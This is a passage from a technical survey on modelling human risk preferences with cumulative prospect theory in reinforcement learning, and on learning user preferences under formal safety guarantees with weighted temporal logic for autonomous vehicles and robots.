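For a gain, πᵢ is w⁺(chance of doing at least this well) − w⁺(chance of doing better). For a loss, it is w⁻(chance of doing at least this badly) − w⁻(chance of doing worse). On this account, people give the most weight to extreme outcomes. In the example with 20 outcomes, the best one gets 13% and an outcome of 100 gets only 2.5%, although both have a true probability of 5%.

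The general formula also covers continuous outcomes. Let u⁺(x) be the value of a gain, or zero if x is a loss, and let u⁻(x) be the size of a loss's value, or zero if x is a gain. Then

C(X) = ∫₀^∞ w⁺(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫₀^∞ w⁻(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz

Without any distortion of values or probabilities, this is the ordinary average, so expected utility is a special case.

### The two routes again

Suppose the rider in the earlier example regards the steady route's 25 minutes as normal. The steady route then scores 0, and the fast route offers a 90% chance of gaining 5 minutes and a 10% chance of losing 35:

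C(fast) = 0.712 × 5^0.88 − 0.170 × 2.25 × 35^0.88 = 2.9 − 8.7 = −5.8

The rider takes the steady route, although it is a minute slower on average. Removing parts of the calculation shows where the result comes from:

| Version of the calculation | Score of the fast route |
|---|---|
| Plain minutes and true probabilities | +1.0 |
| Exponent of 0.88 only | +1.4 |
| Exponent and loss factor | −1.4 |
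| Exponent and probability weighting | −1.0 |
| All three | −5.8 |

Either the loss factor or the probability weighting alone is enough to reverse the choice. The fast route has the lower average time as long as the chance of a jam is below 12.5%, but a rider with the median parameters would choose it only if that chance were below 2% or 3%.

Someone also has to choose the reference point. A rider who had counted on a 20-minute trip would see the steady route as a certain loss of 5 minutes. The steady route would still have the higher CPT value, but only narrowly, at −9.3 against −9.8. The parameters matter too, because the median values describe a typical participant in an experiment rather than the person in the car. A rider with a free afternoon may be content with the fast route. The earlier weight on lateness also led to the steady route without distorting any probability, so the choice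 of that route alone is poor evidence for CPT.

### Learning a policy with CPT-Q

A trip involves many decisions, and there are two ways to apply CPT to it. Prashanth and colleagues score the total result of the trip. This is the more natural reading of the theory, but it rules out the Bellman equation, which lets a planner calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Ramasubramanian and colleagues apply CPT separately at every step, which lets them keep an equation of this kind.

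Their central quantity, CPT-Q, is the distorted cost of taking action a in state s and then following policy π. If ρ denotes the CPT value, the operator that updates it is

(T Q)(s, a) = ρ( c(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) Σₐ′ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′) )

Read literally, the formula averages over the next states s′ before ρ can distort their probabilities. The algorithms instead draw next states at random and apply ρ to the resulting totals, which is evidently the intended meaning.

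To estimate ρ, an agent collects n samples and sorts them from lowest to highest, X₍₁₎ to X₍ₙ₎. Prashanth and colleagues then calculate one sum for gains and one for losses:

C⁺ = Σᵢ u⁺(X₍ᵢ₎)·[w⁺((n − i)/n) − w⁺((n − i − 1)/n)]

C⁻ = Σᵢ u⁻(X₍ᵢ₎)·[w⁻(i/n) − w⁻((i − 1)/n)]

Both sums run from i = 1 to n − 1, and the estimate is C⁺ − C⁻. Sorting is necessary because the weight of an outcome depends on its rank. For ten trips on the fast route, one of which hits the jam, the formula gives −6.2. The exact value is −5.8. The difference arises because the first sum leaves out the best sample, and it disappears as n grows. (Ramasubramanian and colleagues use nearly the same sums, but a sign error in the printed version produces probabilities above 1.)

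They put the estimate to work in two algorithms. CPT-SARSA takes an action repeatedly from the same state, estimates ρ from the samples and moves the stored value some of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(ρ − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α is 1 divided by the number of visits to that state and action. CPT-Actor-Critic updates Q the same way but also stores a separate score for each action. It adjusts this score by comparing the action's value with that of a reference action, and the scores determine how often the agent picks each action. Both algorithms need many samples from one state, which are easy to get in a simulator but not on the road, where a car cannot return to the same moment at a junction.

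Applying CPT at every step also makes the value of a trip depend on how many steps an engineer divides it into, which presumably has no bearing on a person's attitude to the trip. Suppose a certain cost of 100 lies at the end of ten steps that are otherwise free. The exponent of 0.88 is applied once per step, so the cost counts as only 3.6 at the start, even without discounting. Dividing the trip also changes how probabilities are weighted. If a jam requires two independent events that each have a 10% chance, its true probability is 1%. Scoring the whole trip gives this loss a weight of 4.0%, while weighting the two events separately gives 2.9%.

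### Does the learning settle?

Ramasubramanian and colleagues argue that the operator is a contraction, meaning it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by at least the factor γ. The estimates then converge to a unique solution with probability one if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rates shrink at a suitable pace.

This depends on how steep the value function is, which their stated conditions do not limit. With the usual factor of 2.25, the slope at a loss of 10 is 2.25 × 0.88 × 10^−0.12 = 1.5. If γ is 0.9, a small error in the estimated future loss grows by a factor of 1.35 instead of shrinking. Errors also grow at any other loss below about 123 units. The experiments avoid this problem because they omit the factor of 2.25.

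Borkar and Chandak (2021), in *Prospect-theoretic Q-learning*, studied a related algorithm without such limits on steepness. It applies an S-shaped function to the estimated future reward but does not change the probabilities. They proved that the estimates still settle, but that they can settle at more than one point, and the starting values influence which one the agent reaches. Two cars with identical riders could therefore learn different policies if their software started from different values.

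Ramasubramanian and colleagues assume that the weighting functions are Lipschitz continuous, which means that their slope never exceeds some fixed limit. The functions that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to people's choices do not meet this condition, because their slope grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For gains, a chance of 1 in 100 is weighted at about 5.5 times its true probability, a chance of 1 in 10,000 at 36 times and a chance of 1 in a million at 219 times. The experiments use these functions, so the convergence result does not strictly apply to the experiments.

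Such functions are only Hölder continuous, a weaker condition:

|w(x) − w(y)| ≤ H·|x − y|^α

for some constant H and an α below 1. Prashanth and colleagues show that their estimator still converges in this case but may need many more samples. To get within ε of the true value, the required number grows in proportion to 1/ε^(2/α) instead of 1/ε². With α = 0.61, halving the error takes almost 10 times as many samples, compared with 4 times under the Lipschitz condition. The ordinary rate returns if there are only finitely many possible outcomes and the function is well behaved around their cumulative probabilities.

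### Results in a grid world

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested the two algorithms on simulated grids in which an agent had to get from one corner to the opposite corner. The agent moved in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and otherwise slipped to a neighbouring cell. Ordinary cells had a cost of 1. The smaller grid had one obstacle, with a cost of 5, and the larger grid had four, with costs of 10, 20, 30 and 40. The baseline was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that minimizes the expected total cost.

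On the smaller grid, the CPT agents avoided the obstacle on almost all of 100 trial runs, sometimes at a higher total cost because they took a longer route. On the larger grid, the average number of visits to each obstacle was as follows:

| Cost of obstacle | Q-learning | CPT-Actor-Critic | CPT-SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29.82 | 1.87 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 2.81 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 30 | 4.55 | 1.42 | 0.03 |
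| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Risk attitudes probably do not explain most of this large gap. An agent that minimizes average cost should also leave a cell with ten times the cost of its neighbours, so nearly 30 visits per run suggest that the Q-learning agent had not finished learning. On the larger grid, the CPT agents also had lower total costs in most cases, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they gave up average performance for safety.

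The experiment also left out much of the theory. All costs were positive and the loss factor was missing, so the agents never weighed a gain against a loss. The exponent makes large costs count for less, so the only part of CPT that could have made the agents more careful was the overweighting of rare costs. Ramasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the learned behaviour is closer to that of a human user in the same environment, but no people took part. The only baseline was risk-neutral, so it is unclear whether CPT improves on a simpler cautious rule such as conditional value at risk, which averages only the worst outcomes.

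Avoiding danger is weak evidence of human-like risk preferences. Chen (2026), in *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, studied a risk-neutral agent that must avoid an irreversible failure at zero points. In one setting, a safe action adds 1 point, while a risky action adds 24 points with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30. The risky action gains 5.1 points on average, but the best policy is to play safe whenever the agent has fewer than 30 points, because a loss there would cause the failure. Even far from failure, the 30-point loss lowers the agent's prospects about 2.23 times as much as the 24-point win improves them. When both actions lose points on average, the agent gambles near failure to delay it. This resembles the behaviour prospect theory describes, but the agent doesn't distort values or probabilities. Chen does not offer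 the model as an explanation of human behaviour.

Rajabi and colleagues, including some of the people who developed CPT-Q, later extended the approach to continuous states and added noise to the learned values. The noise protects the user's privacy by making it hard for an observer to tell two similar reward functions apart, but it also reduces performance somewhat.

### Drivers at a yellow light and people stacking cups

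*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) provides better evidence by comparing CPT with the noisily rational model on real people. Its CPT model distorts the rewards and probabilities, then puts the results into the same formula for noisy choice that the noisily rational model uses. Both models therefore allow for random mistakes, but only the CPT model can predict that a person will prefer the option with the lower average reward.

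In an online survey, 30 people imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, and stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. The chance of the light turning red was either 5% or 95%. Some questions gave no probability, some stated it directly, and others described it through experience, for example by saying that the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars that accelerated. Participants answered each question once with an 8-second limit and once without.

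Most people chose to stop in every condition. At 95%, stopping was also the better choice on average, and the two models fitted equally well. At 5%, stopping was the worse choice on average, and only the CPT model could account for people choosing it. Kwon and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and actual choices on a logarithmic scale, where lower is better. Across all conditions, the CPT model scored −5.7 and the noisily rational model −3.3. When one option was far better than the other, people picked it 93% of the time, so the difference between the models matters mainly when the options are close on average.

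The next task was to stack cups with a robot arm. A stable tower always earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time, for an average of 21. Fifty people took part online and learned the risk from videos in which four of five unstable towers fell. Most chose the stable tower. The CPT model fit these choices better, scoring −8.7 compared with −1.3 for the noisily rational model, which cannot predict that a majority will choose the option with the lower average. The closest it can get is an even split.

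These scores make the CPT model look better than it is. In the cup task, Kwon and colleagues fitted each model to the proportion of people who chose each tower, then measured its error on the same proportion. A model with several adjustable parameters can match a single proportion almost perfectly, even if it misdescribes how people make decisions. The researchers acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce, and note that both models had the same amount of data.

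Ten people then built towers with a real robot. After ten practice rounds, each built one tower with a robot that used the noisily rational model and one with a robot that used the CPT model. The noisily rational model predicted that people would choose the unstable tower, but they built the stable one in 75% of trials, so the robot often reached for the cup they wanted. With the CPT robot, people finished significantly faster and the arm travelled a shorter distance. They also rated the work as more efficient. Their preference for the CPT robot fell just short of significance, and differences on the other rating scales were not significant.

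The lab study shows that a robot works better with people when it correctly predicts what they will do, but not that it needs CPT to make those predictions. A robot that had simply counted which tower people usually build would have reached for the same cups. The robot also had to know the points and probabilities that people faced. These studies tested only single decisions, although a grid-world experiment that Kwon and colleagues describe in an appendix also favoured CPT for longer sequences. The robot used CPT to anticipate its partner and still maximized its own expected reward, so the results do not show whether a machine ought to copy human distortions when it makes a risky choice on someone's behalf.

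### The standard parameters often predict the wrong choice

If CPT is to guide a system before it has data on its user, the natural starting point is the set of median parameters. For the cup task, they give

stable tower: 20^0.88 = 14.0

unstable tower: 0.261 × 105^0.88 = 15.7

They therefore favour the tower most people did not build. The prediction changes if the exponent is below about 0.81, so the study's good fit depends on re-estimated parameters.

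The same check gives mixed results on the examples in the two papers that introduced this approach. Ramasubramanian and colleagues illustrate human attitudes to risk with a choice between a certain $500 and a 10% chance of $5,000. They state that people take the certain gain but prefer the gamble when both amounts are losses. Prashanth and colleagues use a 50% chance of $1,000 instead. The table below takes zero as the reference point.

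| Choice | Score of certain option | Score of gamble | Choice under median parameters | Choice people are said to make |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain $500, or 10% chance of $5,000 | 237 | 335 | Gamble | Certain |
| Lose $500, or 10% chance of losing $5,000 | −534 | −689 | Certain | Gamble |
| Gain $500, or 50% chance of $1,000 | 237 | 184 | Certain | Certain |
| Lose $500, or 50% chance of losing $1,000 | −534 | −446 | Gamble | Gamble |
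| Traffic Policy 1 or Policy 2 | 437 | 939 | Gamble | Certain |

With these parameters, the theory gets the 50% gambles right and the others wrong because it overweights small probabilities. People who overweight a 10% chance of winning should like long shots, and those who overweight a 10% chance of losing should pay to avoid it, as they do when they buy insurance. So "safe with gains, risky with losses" fairly summarizes CPT only when the probabilities are not small. Prashanth and colleagues themselves note that people often prefer a one-in-a-million chance of a million dollars to a certain dollar.

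The car's rider avoids the fast route largely because a 10% chance of a jam gets a weight of 17%. The same weight makes a certain loss of $500 better than a 10% chance of losing $5,000, but people in the example choose the gamble. A designer who uses the median parameters therefore cannot reproduce both choices.

There is also little reason to expect one set of parameters to work everywhere. Chen cites two meta-analyses, from 2024 and 2025, which found that estimates of loss aversion depend on the range of gains and losses that researchers offer. In another experiment, changing the set of gambles reduced or even reversed loss aversion. An obvious response is to fit the parameters to each user. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) also uses CPT in reward learning, to model how a person makes pairwise choices.

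### Optimizing the whole trip

Scoring the total result avoids the oddities of applying CPT at every step, but without a Bellman equation the system needs another way to find a good policy. Prashanth and colleagues represent the policy as a list of adjustable numbers. Their algorithm shifts all the numbers at once in a random direction and then in the opposite direction, simulates both versions, and moves towards the one with the higher CPT value.

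They tried this on simulated traffic lights. The reference point was the delay under lights with fixed timing, so a shorter delay was a gain and a longer one a loss. After training, the policy that optimized CPT had the highest CPT value, followed by one that used the value function without probability weighting, and then one that minimized average delay. This confirms that the algorithm works, since a policy that optimizes a score should do best on that score. But it is little evidence of what drivers want, because they didn't ask any drivers which lights they preferred.

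Random nudges become inefficient when a policy has many parameters. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore derived a formula for the direction of improvement. If θ is the list of parameters, R the total reward of a run and hₜ the history up to step t, then

∇J(θ) = E[ φ(R) · Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ]

The sum points in the direction that makes the actions of that run more likely. Ordinary policy-gradient methods multiply it by R, so that good runs become more frequent. The CPT version multiplies it by φ(R), which is

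φ(r) = ∫₀^{u⁺(r)} w⁺′(P(u⁺(R′) > z)) dz − ∫₀^{u⁻(r)} w⁻′(P(u⁻(R′) > z)) dz

where R′ is the total reward of another run under the same policy and w′ is the slope of the weighting function. The slope is steep near 0 and 1, so unusually good and unusually bad runs have extra influence. The algorithm estimates φ by sorting a batch of runs, much as the earlier estimator did, and then takes a step in the resulting direction. In simulated grids, its advantage over the method of random nudges increased with the size of the grid.

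Lepel and Barakat also show that the best policy for a whole trip has two features that the best policy for expected reward does not need. One is memory of the reward so far. A car whose rider regards 25 minutes as normal has to know how much time has already passed, because the same five-minute delay may only reduce a gain on one trip but cause a loss on another. The car needs only the running total, the current state and the time, not the whole route.

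The other feature is that choosing at random can score higher than either definite choice. Suppose an agent can accept or refuse an even bet to win or lose 10, and ignore the value function for simplicity. Refusing scores 0, and accepting scores 10 × (0.421 − 0.454) = −0.33. But if the agent accepts at random one time in five, it has a 10% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, and the score is 10 × (0.186 − 0.170) = +0.16. This happens because the median parameters overweight a small chance of winning slightly more than a small chance of losing. A rider would probably not want a car to choose its route at random for this reason.

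The method has mathematical limits too. Its guarantees require weighting functions whose slopes change smoothly, and the standard ones violate this at probabilities of 0 and 1. To fix this, Lepel and Barakat cut off a small piece at each end and stretch the rest to fit. This repair most affects rare events, where human distortion is strongest. The algorithm converges to policies that no small change would improve to first order, but these may not be the best overall.

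The tests were again simulations, and they took the user's value and weighting functions as known. In one, an agent chose between a certain gain of 2 and an even chance of 5 or nothing, then between the corresponding losses. The CPT agent took the certain gain but gambled on the loss. Neither an agent that maximized average reward nor one with a fixed aversion to risk did both. However, Lepel and Barakat used an exponent of 0.6. With the median parameters, the certain loss would score −4.14 and the gamble −4.21, so the agent would choose the certain loss too.

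### Guarantees and games

Learning algorithms of this kind approach the answer only in the limit and don't show how close they are. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (Brihaye, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the first deterministic algorithms that stop at a chosen precision when the model is known. It considers tasks in which the reward depends on which target state the system reaches first. The method computes the achievable combinations of probabilities of reaching the targets, then searches these for the highest CPT value. Policies again need random choices, but they don't need memory because there is no running total to track. The worst-case running time is exponential for decision problems but polynomial for evaluating a fixed policy.

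Other recent work uses CPT to model the people a machine interacts with. A paper in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) trains agents over a range of CPT parameters to produce policies for partners with varied attitudes to risk, without human data. In *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics*, Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi (2026) simulated repeated two-player games between CPT "humans" and AI agents that maximize expected reward. The two kinds of player were barely distinguishable in some games, while in others the results matched known anomalies of prospect theory or were unexpected. Waldner and colleagues do not present the model as a prediction of how people will behave.

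Games are harder than single decisions because, under prospect theory, an equilibrium (a state in which no player gains by changing strategy alone) may not be guaranteed to exist. In *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games*, Krishnan, Malfoy and colleagues (2026) describe a learning algorithm that reaches an equilibrium from any starting point. It applies to games in which one shared function tracks every player's incentives and meets a further mathematical condition. The algorithm still reaches an equilibrium if players add noise to their updates to hide them from one another.

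## The view that preferences should be written down and guaranteed

Neither a learned reward function nor a CPT value specifies what a machine must never do. If the learned weight on saving time is high enough, a car's highest-scoring option at a stop sign may be to slow down and roll through. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that drivers sometimes prefer this, although it is illegal.

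Researchers in formal methods, a field that states requirements mathematically and proves that systems meet them, think preferences for safety-critical machines should be written explicitly, for example as a set of weights or a logical formula. An engineer can then read the preference, and an algorithm can turn it into a controller with a proof that it meets its requirements. Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay (2025), in *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic*, object that learning methods generally assume users prefer and demonstrate safe behaviour, an assumption that can be fatal when a user cannot judge what is safe.

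One difficulty with this view is that nobody knows a user's preferences exactly. Its proponents answer that a proof can start from an approximate preference, as long as someone states how far off it may be.

### A rescue robot with two objectives

*Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (Chen, Boggess and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that must reach a victim in a burning city. The model is a Markov decision process in which each state is a road junction and each action is a road the robot can take. Because of noisy sensors, a move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. The robot's two objectives are to travel as few road blocks and pass as few fire zones as possible.

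No route is both the shortest and the safest. A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan improves one objective without making another worse, and the Pareto curve shows the results of all such plans. On this map the curve has three corners, A, B and C, which run from the shortest route to the safest. The robot can achieve the results between them only if it chooses at random.

Plan B averages 6.66 blocks and 1.12 fire zones, while plan C averages 8.89 blocks and no fire zones. A move that fails one time in ten takes 1.11 attempts on average, so plan B is evidently a six-block route through one fire zone and plan C an eight-block route around the fires.

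To choose between them, the robot needs weights that add up to 1:

cost = w₁ · distance + w₂ · risk

Chen and colleagues represent the user's preference as an interval for each weight. In their example, the distance weight lies in [0.2, 0.7] and the risk weight in [0.5, 0.9]. The weights sum to 1, so a risk weight of at least 0.5 limits the distance weight to between 0.2 and 0.5. The extreme (distance, risk) pairs are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5).

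With equal weights, B is better because its weighted sum of distance and risk is 3.9, compared with 4.4 for C. With weights of 0.2 on distance and 0.8 on risk, C is better, with a sum of 1.8 compared with 2.2 for B. The choice switches at a distance weight of about one third. Whatever the user's weights are, the best plan therefore has an expected distance between 6.66 and 8.89 and an expected risk between 0 and 1.12. These ranges become the requirement the controller must meet.

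### A controller that leaves choices open

Chen and colleagues compute a multi-strategy, which, unlike an ordinary policy, can allow several actions in the same state. If the fire spreads and blocks a road, the robot can take another allowed road without replanning. A multi-strategy is sound if every policy that follows it keeps the expected total of each objective within the bounds. They look for the most permissive sound multi-strategy, which forbids the fewest actions in the states the robot can reach.

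The search is an integer program with a yes-or-no variable for whether the controller allows each action in each state. For each state and objective, two real-valued variables give the lowest and highest expected totals the robot could accumulate from that state onwards. For every allowed action, the highest total must be at least the action's cost plus the average of the highest totals in the states it may lead to, and the lowest total must be at most the action's cost plus the average of the lowest totals in those states. Further constraints keep at least one action open in every reachable state and hold the totals at the starting state within the required bounds. The solver minimizes the number of forbidden actions, and breaks ties in favour of a narrower range of totals.

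The program for the rescue map has 15 yes-or-no variables, 44 ordinary ones and 90 constraints, and takes less than a second to solve. The resulting controller allows exactly two policies, B and C.

The printed program differs slightly from the definition. The definition excludes states that the robot can no longer reach, but the program counts all actions in those states as forbidden. The program therefore favours controllers that keep more of the map reachable. A designer may well want this, but the result can differ from the stated optimum.

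### What the bounds let through

Chen and colleagues say that a robot still satisfies the human's preferences when it switches to another allowed action. This is true only in a weak sense, because the bounds apply to each objective separately. Suppose the map also had an eight-block route through one fire zone. It would average 8.89 blocks and 1.11 fire zones, so both totals would be within the bounds. But B is shorter with the same risk, and C is safer at the same length, so no weights would make this route the best. A search for the most permissive controller would tend to allow it anyway, because the goal is to allow more actions. The rescue map happens to have no such route within the bounds.

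With three or more objectives, the bounds can also be too tight. The algorithm finds the best plan for each extreme set of weights and takes the smallest and largest totals among these plans. For two objectives this works, since a higher weight on distance can only shorten the best route. For three it can fail. Suppose the first weight is fixed at 0.4 and the second ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, with the third making up the difference, and there are three plans with these costs:

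| Plan | Three objectives | Cost at (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) | Cost at (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | Cost at (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, 0, 10 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Q | 5, 10, 0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| R | 8, 2, 2 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

P and Q are the best plans at the extreme weights, and both score 5 on the first objective. The algorithm would therefore require a score of exactly 5 and rule out R, even though R is the best plan for a user whose weights are in the middle of the range. A designer could fix this by also testing weights inside the range, which would take more computation.

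The guarantee also covers only average risk. A robot with an expected risk of 1.12 fire zones may pass through more on an unlucky run, so the guarantee does not protect someone who dreads that outcome. Like any proof of this kind, it depends on the model being accurate. It no longer applies if moves succeed less than nine times in ten or the fire is not where the map shows it.

### Large models and 100 users

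Chen and colleagues tested the method on three families of models with a one-hour time limit. The largest model, of a surveillance drone whose operator gets tired, has 113,901 states. Its integer program has more than 700,000 constraints, and the solver needed 15.3 seconds for narrow weight intervals and 43.8 seconds for wide ones. But the method reached the time limit on a model of agents forming a team, which has only 12,475 states, with both narrow and wide intervals. The paper's introduction mentions more than a million states, but no model in the results is that large.

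The drone result is less impressive than one would expect from the number of states. The model has 119,897 state-action pairs, so at most 5,996 of its states offer any choice. With wide intervals, the controller left more than one action open in all 5,996, so it forbade nothing. With narrow intervals, it left a choice in only one state. An interval that covers nearly every possible preference therefore guarantees almost nothing. It is also hard to predict from a model's size how long the solver will need. A scheduling model with 57,086 states and more real choices took 132.5 seconds with narrow intervals and 14.6 seconds with wide ones, the reverse of the drone's pattern.

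In the online user study, 100 people looked at a grid map and considered how a robot should balance distance, risk and the number of packages it collects. Each person expressed a preference in four ways, and the spread of the resulting weights gave that person's intervals. For each of three maps, participants then saw one plan based on their intervals and one arbitrary plan that violated them, without knowing which was which. They chose the plan based on their preferences 63% of the time and rated it more accurate and more satisfying.

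That is a modest margin over an arbitrary plan. A comparison with a plan computed from one set of weights, such as the average of a person's four answers, would have been more informative, but the study did not include one.

Participants also compared a single plan with a multi-strategy, shown to them as a route with optional branches. They found the multi-strategy more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but did not like either one significantly more. The 56% result is fragile because the test statistics imply that 300 answers were treated as independent, although they came from 100 people who answered three times each. The extra options seem more useful for the robot, which can use them when a road closes, than for the person looking at the plan.

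### Formulas with weights

Averages are a poor way to express traffic rules such as stopping at red lights, which a car should follow every time. Signal temporal logic suits such rules better, because it describes what a signal, such as a car's speed or position, must do over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window, together with "and", "or" and "not".

A signal either meets or fails a formula in this logic, and the formula's robustness is the margin by which it does so, with a negative number meaning that it fails. For a simple condition such as S ≥ 1, the robustness is S − 1. "And" and "always" take the smallest margin among their parts, since one failure makes them false, while "or" and "eventually" take the largest.

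Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2020), in *Specifying User Preferences using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, added weights so that users could rank the parts of a formula by importance. One of their examples has two parts:

φ = always from time 1 to 6 (S ≥ 1), and always from time 2 to 5 (S ≤ 3)

The first part has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 2. Dividing each by their sum gives normalized weights of 2/3 and 1/3. A part's margin is multiplied by 1 minus its normalized weight if the part is met, and by its normalized weight if the part is broken.

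| Signal | First part | Second part | Score (the smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets both parts by 0.25 | 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083 | 2/3 × 0.25 = 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Breaks both parts by 0.25 | 2/3 × −0.25 = −0.167 | 1/3 × −0.25 = −0.083 | −0.167 |

In both rows, the more important part determines the score, so a controller trying to raise it must first move the signal further from the more important limit.

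Every multiplier is positive, so it can change a margin's size but not its sign. At each level of the formula, the smallest or largest of the weighted margins therefore has the same sign as it would without weights. The final score is positive exactly when the unweighted score is, so weights can change how well a signal meets the rules but not whether it meets them.

Another of Mehdipour and colleagues' examples shows an important limit of this result. A car has to reach a green area within seven steps, stay in its lane and avoid a blocked stretch of road, but the blocked stretch lies across its lane. It can either drive through the blockage or leave the lane, so every trajectory breaks the formula and has a negative score. If avoiding the blockage has the higher weight, the car changes lane. With the weights reversed, it would drive through the blockage. When no plan satisfies all the rules,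 the weights therefore determine which rule the car breaks. In such an emergency, an engineer would presumably not want to use weights learned from a passenger's braking preferences.

### Learning the weights of a traffic rule

Mehdipour and colleagues assumed that somebody already knew the weights, but Karagulle and her collaborators learn them from a user's comparisons between pairs of trajectories. Engineers write the formula, and an algorithm looks for weights that give the user's preferred trajectory the higher score in as many pairs as possible. Because the weights stay positive, a trajectory that breaks the formula always scores below one that follows it. If the user prefers a rolling stop where the formula requires a full one, the method cannot fit that answer.

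The stop-sign rule in the 2023 study requires the car's speed to be exactly zero. No car can be slower than stopped, so the best possible margin for this rule is zero, and it stays zero whatever weight multiplies it. All legal stops would then tie. Karagulle and colleagues solved this by replacing the speed condition with a yes-or-no signal whose margin is plus or minus infinity. This still rules out every illegal stop, but the rest of the formula determines how legal stops compare.

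Eight people aged 25 to 35 compared 50 pairs of simulated trajectories for both a stop sign and a pedestrian crossing. All the trajectories obeyed the rules. The researchers fitted the weights to 35 of the pairs by trying 1,000 random sets of weights, and tested the fitted weights on the other 15. They compared the results with the Bradley-Terry model and with a standard classifier, the support vector machine. In a separate test on one participant's data, they checked whether each method ranked a legal trajectory above an illegal one.

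| Test | Weighted formula | Bradley-Terry | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts choices at the stop sign | 77.0% | 75.7% | 76.7% |
| Predicts choices at the crossing | 91.4% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Prefers legal to illegal, after training on legal pairs only | 100% | 40% | 31% |
| Prefers legal to illegal, after training that included illegal examples | 100% | 87% | 100% |

The formula predicted people's choices about as well as the other methods, so the guarantee did not reduce accuracy here. The 100% figures follow from the mathematics and needed no experiment, but the experiment did show that the alternatives preferred the illegal trajectory more often than not when their training data contained only legal ones. The classifier made no mistakes once it had seen 50 examples of violations, but nothing guarantees that it would catch violations of a different kind. An engineer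 could also give the other methods the same protection by discarding illegal trajectories before ranking the rest. The formula's advantage over such a filter is that it contains both the rule and the preference, and existing tools can build a controller from it.

The researchers found that fifty comparisons can overwhelm people. In *Incorporating Logic in Online Preference Learning for Safe Personalization of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Karagulle, Ozay and colleagues therefore chose each question by its expected information gain, as many reward-learning methods do. They put participants in an immersive driving simulator, where the car approached a pedestrian crossing or overtook another vehicle. The learned weights agreed with 94% of the answers used for learning and 79% of the answers in a later check, or 86% where the model was confident.

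Trying random weights does not always find the best ones. The 2025 paper by Karagulle and colleagues turns the search into an integer program that a solver can in principle complete. Weights at different levels of a formula multiply each other, and solvers handle products badly, so the method takes logarithms to turn the products into sums. Since negative numbers have no logarithm, it first removes the parts of the formula whose margin has the opposite sign to that of the whole formula. These parts can never affect the score.

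In a simulated navigation task with five comparisons, reversing one answer changed the robot's path. Another test applied the method to Formula 1, using finishing orders instead of anyone's preferences. The method learned weights from three past races at Monza and predicted the order of the 2025 race. When cars that did not start or finish were left out, the integer program ordered 92.9% of the training pairs correctly, compared with 86.7% for random search, but it did no better on the 2025 race (81.7% against 82.5%). With those cars included, it scored 85.3% on the 2025 race, while random search averaged 78.8%. What the experts put into the formula mattered more than how thoroughly the algorithm searched. Removing lap times from the formula cut the program's score to 64.7%, even though it fitted the past races better.

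### Rankings that no weights can produce

A formula may also be unable to represent a user's preference, whatever the weights. Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026), in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank*, examine this for the first time. Their simplest example is "x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0", with the score min(w₁x, w₂y), and four signals:

| Signal | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 |
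| 2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 8 |

There are 24 ways to rank four signals. The paper lists seven that the formula can produce, but checking every ratio of w₁ to w₂ gives only six. Signals 1 and 4, the two extremes, can never both rank above 2 and 3, because "and" scores a signal by its weakest part and each extreme has a very weak one. If x and y are a car's margins on two traffic rules, the formula cannot represent a rider who prefers either extreme to a compromise.

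Writing the same formula twice, joined by "or", makes all 24 rankings possible. The new formula has the same logical meaning, but each copy has its own weights. Joining the copies with "and" does not help. Engineers could therefore rewrite a specification to make it more flexible without changing which behaviour it allows, though Karagulle and colleagues cannot yet tell in general which rewritings will work.

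They also tested the navigation formula from the earlier work. The formula can rank some sets of at least 45 signals in every possible order, but their test could not confirm this for twelve similar trajectories of one robot. The test can confirm that a formula is flexible enough but cannot rule it out, so it remains unknown whether the formula can rank those twelve trajectories in every order.

### Can users write specifications?

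Few passengers could write a temporal logic formula, and the weights are hard to interpret even for someone who knows the notation. In the version that multiplies each margin by its weight, a smaller weight makes a part of an "and" formula more decisive when the margins are equal. If "not" is placed in front of the formula, the part with the larger weight is more decisive. Karagulle and colleagues conclude that only the resulting order of trajectories is easy to interpret, not the size of a weight.

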